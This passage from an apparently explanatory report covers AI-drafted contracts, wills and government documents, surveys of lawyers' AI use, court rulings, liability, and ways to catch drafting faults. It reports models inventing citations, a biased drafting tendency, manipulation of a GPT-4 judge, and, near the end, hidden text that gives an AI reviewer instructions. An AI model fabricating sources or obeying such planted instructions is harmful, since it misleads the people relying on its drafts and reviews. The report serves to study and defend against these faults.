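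The evidence that models favour companies is less direct for drafting than for advice. In the clause test described earlier, four small models tended to put too much risk on customers, but the prompts were designed to provoke failures. A bias towards companies is still plausible, because companies write most consumer contracts and models learn from their wording. A company using a biased model would get a one-sided draft without asking for it, and a customer could not tell that draft from one that a seller had deliberately steered. Nobody seems to have traced a real contract's terms to this bias.

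### Why sabotage may add little

A sceptic would say that few people need to plant a clause secretly, because they can write it openly. Hardly any consumers read online terms, so a company gains nothing by hiding an unfair price clause from them. Many of the Boston leases contained unenforceable terms in plain view.

Hiding a clause can be worth less than proposing it openly, even when the other side has a lawyer. Suppose a supplier wants a clause worth $100,000. If the supplier proposes it openly in a draft and the buyer's lawyer has a 70% chance of striking it out, the clause is worth $30,000 on average. If the supplier instead slips it into the final copy, it might have a 90% chance of surviving until signing. But if the buyer later proves the trick, the supplier loses the clause and pays, say, $100,000 in damages and costs. If the chance of proof is q, the secret clause is worth 0.9 ×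 (1 − 2q) × $100,000 on average, which exceeds $30,000 only if q is below one third. Hand's scheme failed this test because his own statement proved the case against him.

Kancelaria Skarbiec cites an experiment in which an irrelevant addition to the worse of two answers changed GPT-4's preference in 40% of cases when the answers were close in quality, but in only 4% to 9% when one was clearly better. If contracts work the same way, manipulating an AI reviewer would mostly help the borderline clauses that skilled negotiators have always pushed for, such as a liability cap that is a little too low.

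This argument is convincing for consumer terms and fairly strong for negotiated contracts, as long as tricks remain easy to prove. If people can plausibly blame a model for an altered clause, q falls and secrecy is worthwhile more often. The argument is weakest for tampered reference documents and biased tools, because the person harmed may be the one who asked for the draft, and people have less reason to suspect their own contract than one the other side wrote.

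## Surveys and reported incidents

The person who asked for a draft is often the only one who could notice that it is one-sided or faulty, so it matters how many people now draft with AI and how closely they check the result. Surveys give a fair idea of how many lawyers use AI. Public knowledge of faults comes mostly from incidents that researchers and journalists uncovered, and the best-known of these involve citations to sources that don't exist.

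### How many lawyers use AI

The State Bar of Texas (2026) found that 62% of Texas attorneys use AI, up from 30% in 2024. Among those users, 63% use ChatGPT and 30% use Westlaw/CoCounsel, the most popular tool made for lawyers. The most common use is legal research (53%).

Other recent surveys give higher figures, but the organisations behind them sell legal software or belong to a company that does. LawNext (2026) reports on a survey by 8am, which makes software for running law firms. Two legal publishers asked similar questions, Law360 for *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) and Bloomberg Law for *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026). The highest figure comes from Ironclad (2026), which sells contract software.

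| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Bar of Texas | Texas attorneys, 2026 | Use AI | 62% |
| 8am, in LawNext (vendor) | More than 1,300 legal professionals, autumn 2025 | Use generative AI tools for work | Nearly 70% |
| Law360 (vendor-owned) | Attorneys at law firms, 2026 | Use AI at least once a week | 70% |
| Bloomberg Law (vendor) | More than 700 lawyers, 2026 | Use AI at work | 83% |
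| Ironclad (vendor) | Legal professionals, 2026 | Use AI for legal work | 92% |

In every survey, most lawyers now use AI, but the results differ by more than sampling error alone can explain. Ironclad's figure for AI use was 74% in 2024, 69% in 2025 and 92% in 2026. Use is unlikely to have fallen in 2025 and then risen that much, so the mix of respondents probably changed.

A survey attached to the LegalBenchmarks.ai comparison of lawyers and AI tools put the share of lawyers who use AI even higher, at 97%, but only 72 people answered it, according to National Law Review. Sampling error alone would still leave the true share between about 90% and 99%. A more serious concern is that people who answer a survey for a study of legal AI tools may not resemble other lawyers.

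In-house lawyers may use AI more often than lawyers at law firms. Law360 found that 56% of in-house lawyers use it three or more times a week, compared with 47% of law-firm attorneys. The law-firm share was 27% a year earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Most In-House Litigation Teams Using Advanced AI, Despite Risks* (2026) describes a poll by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright of more than 400 US in-house counsel and litigation staff. Of those polled, 64% said their departments used customised generative AI, but those teams handle disputes, so the figure is weak evidence about contract work.

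All these figures count people, not documents, so a lawyer who uses ChatGPT only to look up cases counts as a user. Document creation and summary are among the four most common uses in Law360's survey, and contract review is growing quickly. AI is therefore probably drafting more standard text each year, but the share it drafts can't be worked out from the number of users. A single user may affect thousands of contracts by putting one AI-written clause into a company's template, or none by using AI only to draft letters.

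### How closely they check

The D.C. Bar, the professional body for lawyers in Washington, tells its members that they remain responsible for reviewing and verifying the final output however they produced it. But most of the firms in the 8am survey had no formal AI policy or training programme. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026), which compares surveys by 8am and other companies, also finds that AI adoption has outpaced policies and training.

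LexisNexis' *2025–26 Australian Legal AI Survey Report* (2026), a vendor survey of more than 1,000 legal professionals, found that 90% felt confident using AI, up from 75% in 2023–24. Yet 39% named inaccurate or fabricated output as their biggest concern. Lawyers who draft contracts seem even more wary of AI output. Vaquill, which sells legal AI, summarises a July 2026 Law Insider study of 534 transactional lawyers in 75 countries. Only 18% of those using AI made for lawyers were "very confident" in its output, compared with 7% of those using general chatbots. Help with verification was the feature they requested most (20%). The comparison favours the kind of tool Vaquill sells, although the low confidence in both kinds does not help its business.

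A lawyer who distrusts a draft has a reason to read it closely, but may not have the time. People's accounts of their own reading are also unreliable. The older adults in the NameDrop experiment said they spent many minutes reading terms of service, but most spent only seconds on the ones they were shown. Lawyers have much better reasons to read than those volunteers had, but also more reason to overstate how much they read, because admitting they didn't check a draft means admitting to a breach of duty.

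People without lawyers may do less checking. In *Why AI-drafted contracts are creating new risks for legal leaders* (Robbie, 2026), the Australian commercial lawyer Aabid Farouk describes clients who bring in AI-written contracts, often without saying that AI wrote them. He recognises these contracts by clauses that put the client in a bad commercial and legal position. He suspects that the clients thought the job was simple and wanted to save on fees.

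Farouk's account is plausible, but it doesn't show how often AI drafts go wrong. He would have no reason to suspect that ChatGPT wrote a sound contract, and he might blame ChatGPT for a bad clause that the client had copied from an old form. He also sees only the contracts that clients bring to a lawyer. The Association of Lifetime Lawyers' warning about chatbot wills doesn't show how often those wills contain errors either.

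### Reports with invented sources

Three government documents show how such faults come to light. They are not boilerplate, but they were official texts that people were expected to rely on. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* and the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Education Accord NL Available to the Public* (2025) give the publication dates of the two from 2025. CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (2026), from a Stanford research centre, gives the count for the third.

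| Document | Published | What was false | Who found it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's review of automated welfare penalties, Australia | 4 July 2025 | Up to 20 errors, including nonexistent papers and a made-up quotation from a judge | Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law | The following month |
| Education Accord, Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada | 28 August 2025 | At least 15 of about 450 citations | Radio-Canada, the French-language public broadcaster | 15 days |
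| Draft national AI policy, South Africa | 10 April 2026 | At least 6 of 67 academic citations | News24, a news site | Within 16 days |

Rudge, who works at Sydney University, noticed the Australian errors because the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of. The book's title suggested a subject outside her field of public and constitutional law (Newsday, 2025). Rudge said he knew at once that either AI had made the book up or it was "the world's best kept secret". According to Accounting Times, he found over a dozen made-up points attributed to his colleagues, and the Australian Financial Review broke the story.

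Deloitte published a corrected version in October, disclosed that it had used a language model, and repaid the last instalment of its A$440,000 fee. Rudge thought misquoting the judge was more serious than inventing the books, because the government had in effect commissioned an audit of whether it was obeying the law.

The Newfoundland report, a ten-year plan for the province's schools, cost more than $755,000. It cited a 2008 film called *Schoolyard Games*, which does not exist. Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025) traces the title to the University of Victoria's style guide, which uses it as a made-up example of how to cite a film.

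It is less clear who put the false citations in the report. *PCs ‘not prioritizing’ review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal*, from the local news site The Independent, reports that Bernard Davis, the education minister at the time, denied that AI had written the report. The two professors who led the work said the errors must have appeared after they handed it over. After an election, the department under a new minister called the citations "generated by AI" unacceptable and hired an outside firm to check them all, according to The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*. A record of who changed what would have been useful, since even the professors could only guess where the errors came from.

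By then The Independent had found at least four nonexistent sources in another provincial report by Deloitte, a $1.6 million plan for staffing the health system. One was a study of the cost-effectiveness of recruiting health workers locally, which CTV News says was never published. That study could have influenced a province's decision about whether to recruit at home or abroad.

South Africa's communications department first acknowledged discrepancies in its draft AI policy but maintained that they did not affect the policy's substance, according to African Insider (2026). On 26 April the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the whole draft and said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" (allAfrica, *Minister Announces Withdrawal of Draft AI Policy*, 2026). Cabinet had approved it only weeks before. The formal withdrawal appeared in the government gazette on 12 June (ITWeb, 2026). The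 law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts the share of fictitious academic references at 10% or more, slightly above the 9% implied by a count of six out of 67.

Similar cases have followed elsewhere. CISAC cites a count of 26 wrong footnotes out of 492 in a report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) describes AI-invented material in a consultancy's report about AI, and *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases involving governments. At least one such dispute, over US health department grant notices, has reached a court, according to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026).

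### American regulations drafted with AI

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft its regulations, which cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that drafting a rule should take no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting. He wanted a rule to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days.

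At a demonstration in December 2025, more than 100 staff watched a presenter type in a topic and receive what looked like a notice of a proposed rule. One person there recalled that it lacked the text of the regulation itself. The rule writers in the audience could easily notice that, but they would have had far more trouble spotting a missing provision, such as an exemption for emergency vehicles, in a regulation that looked complete.

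The presenter expected Gemini to do 80–90% of the work and staff to correct its errors. But the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since the change of administration, including more than 100 lawyers, so it had fewer people to correct them.

Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* reports that another AI tool, SweetREX, reviewed more than a thousand sections of the US housing department's regulations. Officials presumed its recommendations were correct, and staff who disagreed had to justify their disagreement in writing. Extra effort also discouraged corrections in the experiment with suggested data labels, but here official policy required it. SweetREX also reportedly wrote all of the deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

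Agencies later disclosed more modest uses. In April, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) noted that the Treasury had reported a tool that can pick out regulations to rescind and draft regulatory documents. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reported that by August agencies were using or testing AI mainly to manage public comments on proposed rules. The Transportation Department, for example, used it to sort comments by topic and sentiment. Former officials warned that courts could overturn rules made with AI, because agencies must show reasoned decision-making and it is usually impossible to see how a model reached its answer.

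Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the original plan went ahead. ProPublica learned that the Transportation Department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, then unpublished. The law firm Mintz (2025) describes a lawsuit alleging that agencies including the housing department had failed to answer requests for records on their use of AI in rulemaking. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports concern that AI will make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes the practice, Skerry wrote that it was still unknown whether a rule drafted by Gemini would survive a court challenge.

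### Why the record is full of fake references

Anyone with a library catalogue can check a reference in a few minutes, without legal training or knowledge of the government's plans, and the answer is usually clear. The Education Accord had 15 false citations among 450, so someone who looked up 20 at random would have about an even chance of finding at least one. James LeBlanc, a physicist at Newfoundland's Memorial University, went through the Accord after reading the news and found some of them. He told The Independent that they were easy to find because key statements rested on a single source, which turned out to be fake.

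A missing carve-out gives a reader nothing to look up, so only someone who knows the usual exceptions, and sometimes the particular deal, can notice it. Most contracts and wills are also private, so no journalist will read them. These documents rarely cite academic work, so they lack the one clue that exposed the government reports.

Suppose 1,000 organisations publish policies drafted with AI. Fifty of the policies cite an invented source, and another fifty lack an exception they need. If outsiders discover 60% of the invented sources but each missing exception has only a 1% chance of being discovered, 30 invented sources will come to light, and there is a 61% chance (0.99^50) that no missing exception will. Someone following the news would conclude that AI invents sources but handles exceptions well, although the two faults are equally common here. Even if 200 policies lacked an exception,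 the chance of hearing about none of them would be 13%.

The 60% and 1% figures are invented, but the number of real reports also depends on both how common a fault is and how likely anyone is to find it. A short list of incidents could therefore mean there are few undetected faults or a great many. The percentages from known cases don't show how common faults are either. The false citation rates of 3% in Newfoundland and 9% in South Africa come from documents that attracted attention because they had false citations.

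Some AI-drafted text contains no errors that reveal its origin. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance written by ChatGPT that stopped the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. The other councillors learned this only after the ordinance became law, when Ramiro Rosário, who had proposed it, told the public. Otherwise, it would probably have passed for ordinary council drafting.

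An invented source is evidence about the rest of a document, because it shows that nobody checked the sentence it supports. In both 2025 cases, and at first in South Africa, those responsible insisted that the substance was unaffected. Fortune (2025) reports that Deloitte said so in the corrected Australian version. They may have been right, since AI could have damaged a reference list while tidying it without changing the argument. But the Newfoundland department hired its outside firm to review references and citations, and such a review would not find a recommendation with a missing exception.

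Unlike most faults, invented references can also be counted. DUB's *Ghost references more frequent in Dutch scientific articles* (2026) describes a study of more than 136,000 academic articles by researchers at Dutch universities. About one article in 1,400 cited a nonexistent publication in 2023, and one in 200 by 2026. The magazine De Groene Amsterdammer and Utrecht University's Data School searched several databases for each reference and used a language model to screen the doubtful ones. According to Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026), they then checked extensively by hand and remained cautious about fully automatic detection.

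The closest equivalent for contracts is the search of 100 sovereign bonds for 17 faulty clauses. The scholars could calculate a rate because they checked every contract in a random sample, not just those that had caused trouble. But they could search only for faults that a debt crisis had already exposed.

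## What courts do with unread, mistaken and concealed clauses

Judges in common-law countries, such as England and the United States, start from the text and the signature. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner in Wales signed an order form for a cigarette vending machine without reading it. The machine soon broke down, and a clause in very small print excluded any warranty that the form didn't mention. On appeal, England's High Court held her to the clause. Lord Justice Scrutton wrote that, without fraud or misrepresentation, "it is wholly immaterial whether he has read the document or not". American lawyers call this rule the duty to read. Without it, anyone could escape a bad bargain by claiming not to have read the contract, and the other side could hardly prove otherwise.

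Courts generally hold people to online terms they accepted by clicking "I agree", provided they had a fair chance to see them. Joan Parker-Grennan clicked to accept the terms of Britain's National Lottery website. In 2015 a software fault in one of its games showed her matching numbers for a £1 million prize. The terms made the operator's official record decisive, and that record showed a £10 win. England's Court of Appeal ruled for the operator in 2024. In the American case *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people clicked a "Download" button to get free software, and the only mention of a licence was further down the page, out of sight. A federal appeals court held that they had not agreed to its arbitration clause. Neither result depended on whether anyone had read the terms. Browsing records of software shoppers suggest that hardly anyone reads online terms, so few would be binding if courts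 required people to have read them.

### Extra zeros and missing exceptions

Courts can correct an obvious drafting mistake. In *Chartbrook v Persimmon Homes* (2009), a housebuilder had agreed to pay a landowner extra if the flats it built sold well. Read literally, the formula gave the landowner £4,484,862. The housebuilder said the parties had meant £897,051. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed with the housebuilder, holding that the literal reading made no commercial sense and that something had gone wrong with the wording. The trial judge and two of the three appeal judges had preferred the literal reading, which shows that judges can disagree about whether a mistake is obvious.

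When interpreting a contract, English courts correct its wording only if it is clear both that the wording is wrong and what the parties meant instead. Suppose a contract for 10,000 boxes at $0.50 each gives the total as $5,000,000. Multiplying the two numbers gives $5,000, so both the error and the correction are clear. Scott and colleagues note that American courts are similarly reluctant to reword a contract between sophisticated parties unless the error is easy to verify, such as a price that is wrong by several zeros.

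A missing carve-out usually fails both conditions. If a clause limits a supplier's liability to the fees paid, with no exceptions, the customer may have forgotten to ask for any or may have given them up for a lower price, and the text is the same either way. Even if the court is sure that something is missing, it can't tell what. If six exceptions are common in that kind of contract, the parties could have chosen any of 64 combinations (2^6), including none. The law supplies a few exceptions, since a court may refuse to let the cap cover the supplier's own fraud, but it doesn't supply one for a customer who wanted leaked data excluded from the cap.

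In 2015 the UK Supreme Court refused to fill a gap of this kind. Marks & Spencer had ended an office lease in January 2012 after paying rent up to late March, and the lease had no clause on refunding rent for the remaining weeks. The court would not add one because the lease was long and detailed and worked without it. According to Scott and colleagues, courts in places such as New York go further and presume that parties who left a foreseeable risk out of a financial contract did so on purpose. The loss then stays with whoever suffers it. The faulty clauses in sovereign bonds are good evidence against that presumption, though the pari passu litigation suggests that a court may still enforce a surprising text.

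AI drafting makes the presumption even less realistic, because the parties may never have considered a clause that a model wrote. It could also leave better evidence of what one side wanted. For example, the customer's lawyer might have saved a prompt asking for an exception for leaked data, which the model left out. English courts can rewrite a contract to match an intention that both sides shared, but the customer would still have to show that the supplier intended the same thing.

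### When one side notices and says nothing

The customer's case is much stronger if the supplier spotted the omission. In *Thomas Bates v Wyndham's* (1981), a landlord and tenant signed a lease under which they would periodically agree a new rent. Their earlier leases had provided for an arbitrator if they couldn't agree, but the landlord accidentally left this out of the new one. A director of the tenant company noticed and kept quiet. The Court of Appeal was able to add the arbitration clause because the old leases showed what was missing and the tenant knew of the landlord's mistake. The court that restored the release John Hand had secretly retyped was also concerned about one side exploiting the other's mistake.

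Altering a clause can leave the parties with no enforceable agreement. In a case that did not involve AI, a Michigan appeals court refused in September 2025 to enforce a settlement because the plaintiff had broadened a non-disparagement clause and the defendant had never accepted the change in open court or in a signed document, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2025).

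Software makes it harder to establish who knew about a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led two automated trading programs to agree a price about 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled the trades, arguing that the seller could not have believed the price was genuine. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the seller's programmer knew from writing the program until the trades took place, found that he had not known of any mistake, and ruled against the exchange. A court that followed this approach might let a company benefit from the other party's mistake if the company's AI reviewer had detected it but no person had known. But the programs in *Quoine* followed fixed rules, and the result could differ if an AI reviewer had reported the mistake to a lawyer, who may well have read the report.

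### Terms too unfair to enforce

A person can have good reason to escape a clause even after reading and understanding it. *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965) is the leading American case on unconscionable terms, those too unfair to enforce. Ora Lee Williams had bought household goods on credit from a Washington store for years. The contracts spread each payment over everything she had bought, so she owned nothing outright until she had paid for all of it. She had paid about $1,400 of roughly $1,800 when she missed payments on a stereo, and the store tried to repossess goods bought as far back as 1957. The federal appeals court held that judges could refuse to enforce a contract if the buyer had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favoured the seller, and it sent the case back to the trial court to apply that test.

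The European Union's 1993 directive on unfair terms goes further for consumers, who don't have to show that they lacked a meaningful choice. A term they had no chance to negotiate does not bind them if it unfairly tilts the contract against them. In *Aziz v Catalunyacaixa* (2013), a man in Spain had borrowed €138,000 to buy a home. The contract set interest of 18.75% on late payments and let the bank demand the whole loan after one missed instalment. He lost the home before any court considered whether those terms were fair, because Spanish procedure didn't let him use their unfairness as a defence to stop the eviction. The EU's Court of Justice held that this procedure breached the directive. It also told national judges to ask whether a seller dealing fairly could reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations.

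The directive should still apply when a model writes different terms for each customer, because the test is whether the customer could influence the wording. But it does not let courts review whether a price is fair if the contract states it in plain language. It also does not directly help when a company has left out a useful term.

The Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that judges must strike out an unfair term and may not trim it to a lawful level, because trimming would weaken the deterrent. Suppose a fair cancellation fee is €10 and a company charges €50. If judges trimmed the fee, the company would collect €10 from customers who complained and €50 from everyone else, so it would never earn less than by charging the fair fee. If judges strike out the fee, the company collects nothing from customers who complain, but unless more than 80% complain, it still earns at least as much as it would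 from the fair fee, leaving aside legal costs. Few people who haven't read a clause, or who think it is valid, will complain. The directive therefore also requires EU countries to let consumer organisations or other bodies challenge a term for everyone.

### Wills

Judges who interpret a contract can hear from both sides, but by the time anyone has reason to question a will, the person who knew what it was meant to do is dead. The law therefore requires more care when a will is made. In England, the person making the will must sign it, or acknowledge the signature, in front of two witnesses present at the same time, and each witness must then sign in that person's presence. A witness who is also a beneficiary normally loses the gift. Most American states also require two witnesses. These rules help show that the document is genuine, but they don't check its wording, because the witnesses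 need not read it.

English courts can correct a will on two grounds: a clerical error, or a failure to understand the person's instructions. The leading case is *Marley v Rawlings* (2014). Alfred and Maureen Rawlings wanted matching wills, each leaving everything to the other and then to Terry Marley, whom they treated as a son. Their solicitor handed each the other's will, and they signed. Nobody noticed when Maureen died. After Alfred's death, the couple's two sons, who would inherit if his will failed, challenged it. The UK Supreme Court treated the mix-up as a clerical error and corrected the will. The couple's intentions were never in doubt, because the two wills matched.

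A will is much harder to correct when someone chose words that have the wrong effect. If a solicitor understood the instructions but misjudged the law, neither English ground clearly applies. The same is true if a man tells a chatbot to leave his house to his son without realising that the son will normally take on the mortgage too, because the chatbot has done as he asked. If it left out a gift he had asked for, his family could argue that it had failed to understand his instructions, but it is unclear whether that ground covers software. The saved conversation might then be their best evidence.

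Since 2015, California judges have been able to correct even an unambiguous will if there is clear and convincing evidence of a mistake in the wording and of what the person actually intended. The state's Supreme Court set this rule in a case about Irving Duke, who wrote his own will in 1984. He left his estate to his wife, or to two charities if the couple died at the same moment, but did not say what should happen if she died first, which she did. His nephews argued that the charities should therefore get nothing. Families can use the rule to repair a missing clause only if they have strong evidence, which many lack.

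### Rulings on documents drafted with AI

No ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to depend on a drafting error in a contract, settlement or will written by AI. Todd Janzen, a lawyer writing in Precision Farming Dealer, had not found a court that had interpreted a contract drafted solely by AI. Courts have penalised people for citing cases that AI invented. Florida's Supreme Court will require anyone who files to certify that their citations exist, as LaGrone reports in *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse* (2026), but those rules cover court filings rather than contracts or wills.

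The nearest case concerns a wedding in the Dutch city of Zwolle on 19 April 2025, conducted by a friend of the couple. He kept it light-hearted, asking whether they would go on "supporting each other, teasing each other and embracing each other", as quoted in Arab News' *Dutch couple’s marriage annulled due to ChatGPT speech* (2026). Dutch law requires a couple to declare that they will fulfil the legal duties of marriage, and his text left out this declaration. The public prosecutor asked for the marriage to be removed from the register, and the court heard the case that December, according to a Japanese translation of the ruling by the law firm Buren (2026). The couple argued that they had meant to marry whatever the wording. On 5 January 2026 the court ruled against them, saying that it could not ignore the law.

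The ruling attributes the text to ChatGPT. The couple deny this and say their friend only asked ChatGPT whether his own text was legally valid, according to NL Times' *Couple denies using ChatGPT for wedding ceremony after court annuls marriage* (2026). If they are right, ChatGPT failed to catch the omission but did not cause it. A guest noticed the problem and suggested repeating the vows at the cake-cutting, but the supervising municipal registrar said the ceremony was fine. An official later discovered the omission from an audio recording. Although the couple were alive and agreed about what they had intended, the court could not supply the missing words.

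*Fortis Advisors v. Krafton* involved a sound contract and bad advice from an AI. Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and promised another $250 million if it met revenue targets. The studio's leaders stayed in control, and Krafton could dismiss them only for cause, according to Alston & Bird's *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You*. Krafton then removed them, following most of ChatGPT's recommendations. In March 2026 a Delaware court reinstated the studio's chief executive, extended the period for earning the extra payment and left damages for later, according to eDiscovery Today's *ChatGPT’s Recommendations Key in Defendant’s Strategy to Take Over Plaintiff Company* (2026).

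Alston & Bird add that the case is one of a growing number in which chatbot records have become evidence against the people who used the chatbots. Such records could also matter in disputes over faulty clauses. The tenant's director in the lease case might have denied noticing that the arbitration clause was missing, but a lawyer whose AI reviewer had pointed out the other side's mistake would find it harder to deny knowing about it.

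In a third case, people had drafted the settlement. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024 and signed a release. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, and her lawyer told her she couldn't. According to Nippon, ChatGPT then helped her argue, among other things, that her lawyer had pressed her to sign a blank signature page. In February 2025, the court refused to reopen the case, according to National Law Review.

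The lack of rulings is weak evidence about how often AI drafts go wrong, because a contract drafted in 2024 may not lead to a dispute for years, most disputes settle, and a judge can interpret a clause without knowing whether a model wrote it.

### Who can be made to pay

*Artificial Incompetence?* finds no readily apparent answer to the question of who should be accountable for harm from an AI-drafted contract. Under the duty to read, the loss falls first on the person who signed. In the paper's example, two business partners sign a ChatGPT contract they don't understand, and they are bound by it unless an exception applies. The remaining question is whether they can pass the loss to anyone else.

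Clients can sue a lawyer who carelessly gives them a faulty draft, whether or not AI wrote it, because the lawyer still has a duty to check it. In England, the people who should have inherited can sue too. In *White v Jones* (1995), a man told his solicitors to put his two daughters back into his will, with £9,000 each. The firm delayed, he died before the will was changed, and the House of Lords made the firm pay the daughters what they had lost. Some American states, including Texas, don't allow beneficiaries to sue. Someone who uses a chatbot to save the solicitor's fee has no solicitor to sue if the draft is faulty.

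Courts may strike out an unfair term in text a company supplies, and they generally interpret an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. Janzen asks how the rule on ambiguous terms can work if the drafter is an AI that can't testify about what it meant. This is less of a problem for standard forms, because courts can treat the company that offered the text as its drafter, no matter who or what wrote it. The rule is harder to apply when both sides worked on the contract with the same chatbot.

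Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which contradicted the airline's policy. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800, including interest and fees.

The maker of the tool is the hardest to hold liable, partly because of its own standard terms, which most users will never have read. The December 2024 version of OpenAI's US terms of use limited its liability to the larger of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Under that limit, someone who pays $20 a month and loses $50,000 because of a bad clause could recover at most $240. A court could refuse to enforce such a limit in an extreme case, and European consumers could challenge it under the directive.

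Those terms don't bind people who never agreed to them, and Nippon is suing OpenAI as an outsider. *Nippon v. Open AI Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break her settlement, practising law without a licence and abusing the legal process. Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to end the case, arguing that people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions are responsible, as Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports. It also argues that ChatGPT only predicts words and can't have the knowledge or intent that two of the claims require. Nippon replies that OpenAI is responsible for its product and could see the chats through its own monitoring.

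*Nippon Life v. OpenAI* was still pending on 9 October 2026, according to Kalish's *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026). Kalish points out that Nippon relied on an Illinois law from the 1800s aimed at unlicensed individuals, although a 1917 law banning companies from providing legal services to customers seems the obvious fit. A win for Nippon would therefore not settle whether a user who got a bad clause could recover the loss.

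In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the company behind a general-purpose chatbot was not liable for false output, because it had used the industry's common methods for improving accuracy and had warned users that answers might be wrong, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). On that approach, a maker is largely protected if it takes ordinary care and posts a warning. The European Union's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. But it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, whereas a bad clause usually causes only financial loss.

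Under these rules, the reason to read a document falls on people who are often badly placed to do it. A business that signs a faulty contract bears the loss, but it can hire a lawyer to look for faults. A consumer also bears the loss unless a court steps in, but gains too little from reading any one document to justify the effort. The maker of a drafting tool could test for a fault once and remove it from thousands of contracts, yet it bears almost none of the loss. Making it pay for these losses would give it a reason to test, but it might instead stop drafting for people without lawyers. In the earlier example of one fault shared by 10,000 documents, it would face a 0.5% chance of losing $500 million. OpenAI says in the Nippon case that ChatGPT widens access to justice, and if such tools were withdrawn, some users would lose a contract or will they could not otherwise afford.

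Businesses can negotiate with their software suppliers over who bears this risk, but few seem to have done so. Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters’ Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the start of 2023 and found that they rarely dealt with AI's specific risks.

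## Review and provenance practices that could catch faults

A company that can't recover the cost of a bad clause from its software supplier has to find the clause itself. It can check the text and keep a record of where the text came from (its provenance). A check may reveal that a liability cap lacks an exception for fraud, and the record may then show who deleted the exception and which other contracts have the same gap. Researchers have tested few of these practices on contracts, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks or predates language models.

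### Comparing a document with approved text

A clause library is a set of clauses that a company's lawyers have read and approved. If the library is locked, the drafting software can choose clauses and fill in the blanks, but it can't reword anything. Before anyone signs, comparison software marks every difference between the final document and the approved text.

An ordinary redline compares a draft with the previous draft. If a supplier changes "no more than" to "no less than" in the second draft and nobody notices, the redline between the third and fourth drafts won't show that change, but a comparison with the approved text will. Such a comparison would have exposed John Hand's retyped release before the meeting ended. It also catches a term that a model got wrong, or an exception it deleted, while editing something else.

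Plain comparison software is better than a language model for checking AI edits, because it marks every changed word, even when the result looks right. It should run after every edit, because in tests by Laban and colleagues, models that handled the first few edits well often damaged the document later.

Comparing a contract with approved text can't find a fault that was already in the approved text. The comparison also skips the blanks, which are supposed to vary, so separate software has to check prices and dates against the order. A sound clause in the wrong contract will also pass. If the contract is on the other side's form, there is no approved text to compare it with.

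### Comparing it with the market

When a contract uses someone else's form, software can compare each clause with the same clause in many similar contracts. Wang suggests a narrower version that measures how closely an AI-written clause resembles "control" clauses from trusted sources. Either method could flag a planted clause with odd wording, or a liability cap with no exceptions, since most caps have some.

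Like hiding a clause and having a model predict it, this comparison would flag many unusual terms that the parties wanted, so a lawyer would have to find out which of the flagged terms were deliberate.

Comparing a draft with other contracts on the market would miss any fault that most of them share. *Consequential Damages Clauses* began in a class where a first-year law student said that a real clause on lost profits was hard to read. The teachers thought the clause was gibberish and began to wonder what fraction of the clauses in use were misdrafted. For unenforceable terms, a list of what the law forbids is a better standard than the market.

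### Asking a second model

A model from a different maker than the one that drafted the document can check it for contradictions, missing exceptions and terms that courts refuse to enforce. This check is limited because models from different makers make many of the same mistakes.

A company can probably improve an AI review of a contract by giving the reviewer the facts of the deal and a list of required exceptions, so that it can look for each exception in the clause where it belongs. The software should first remove invisible text, so that the other side can't use it to give the reviewer instructions.

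### Reading the template instead of the copies

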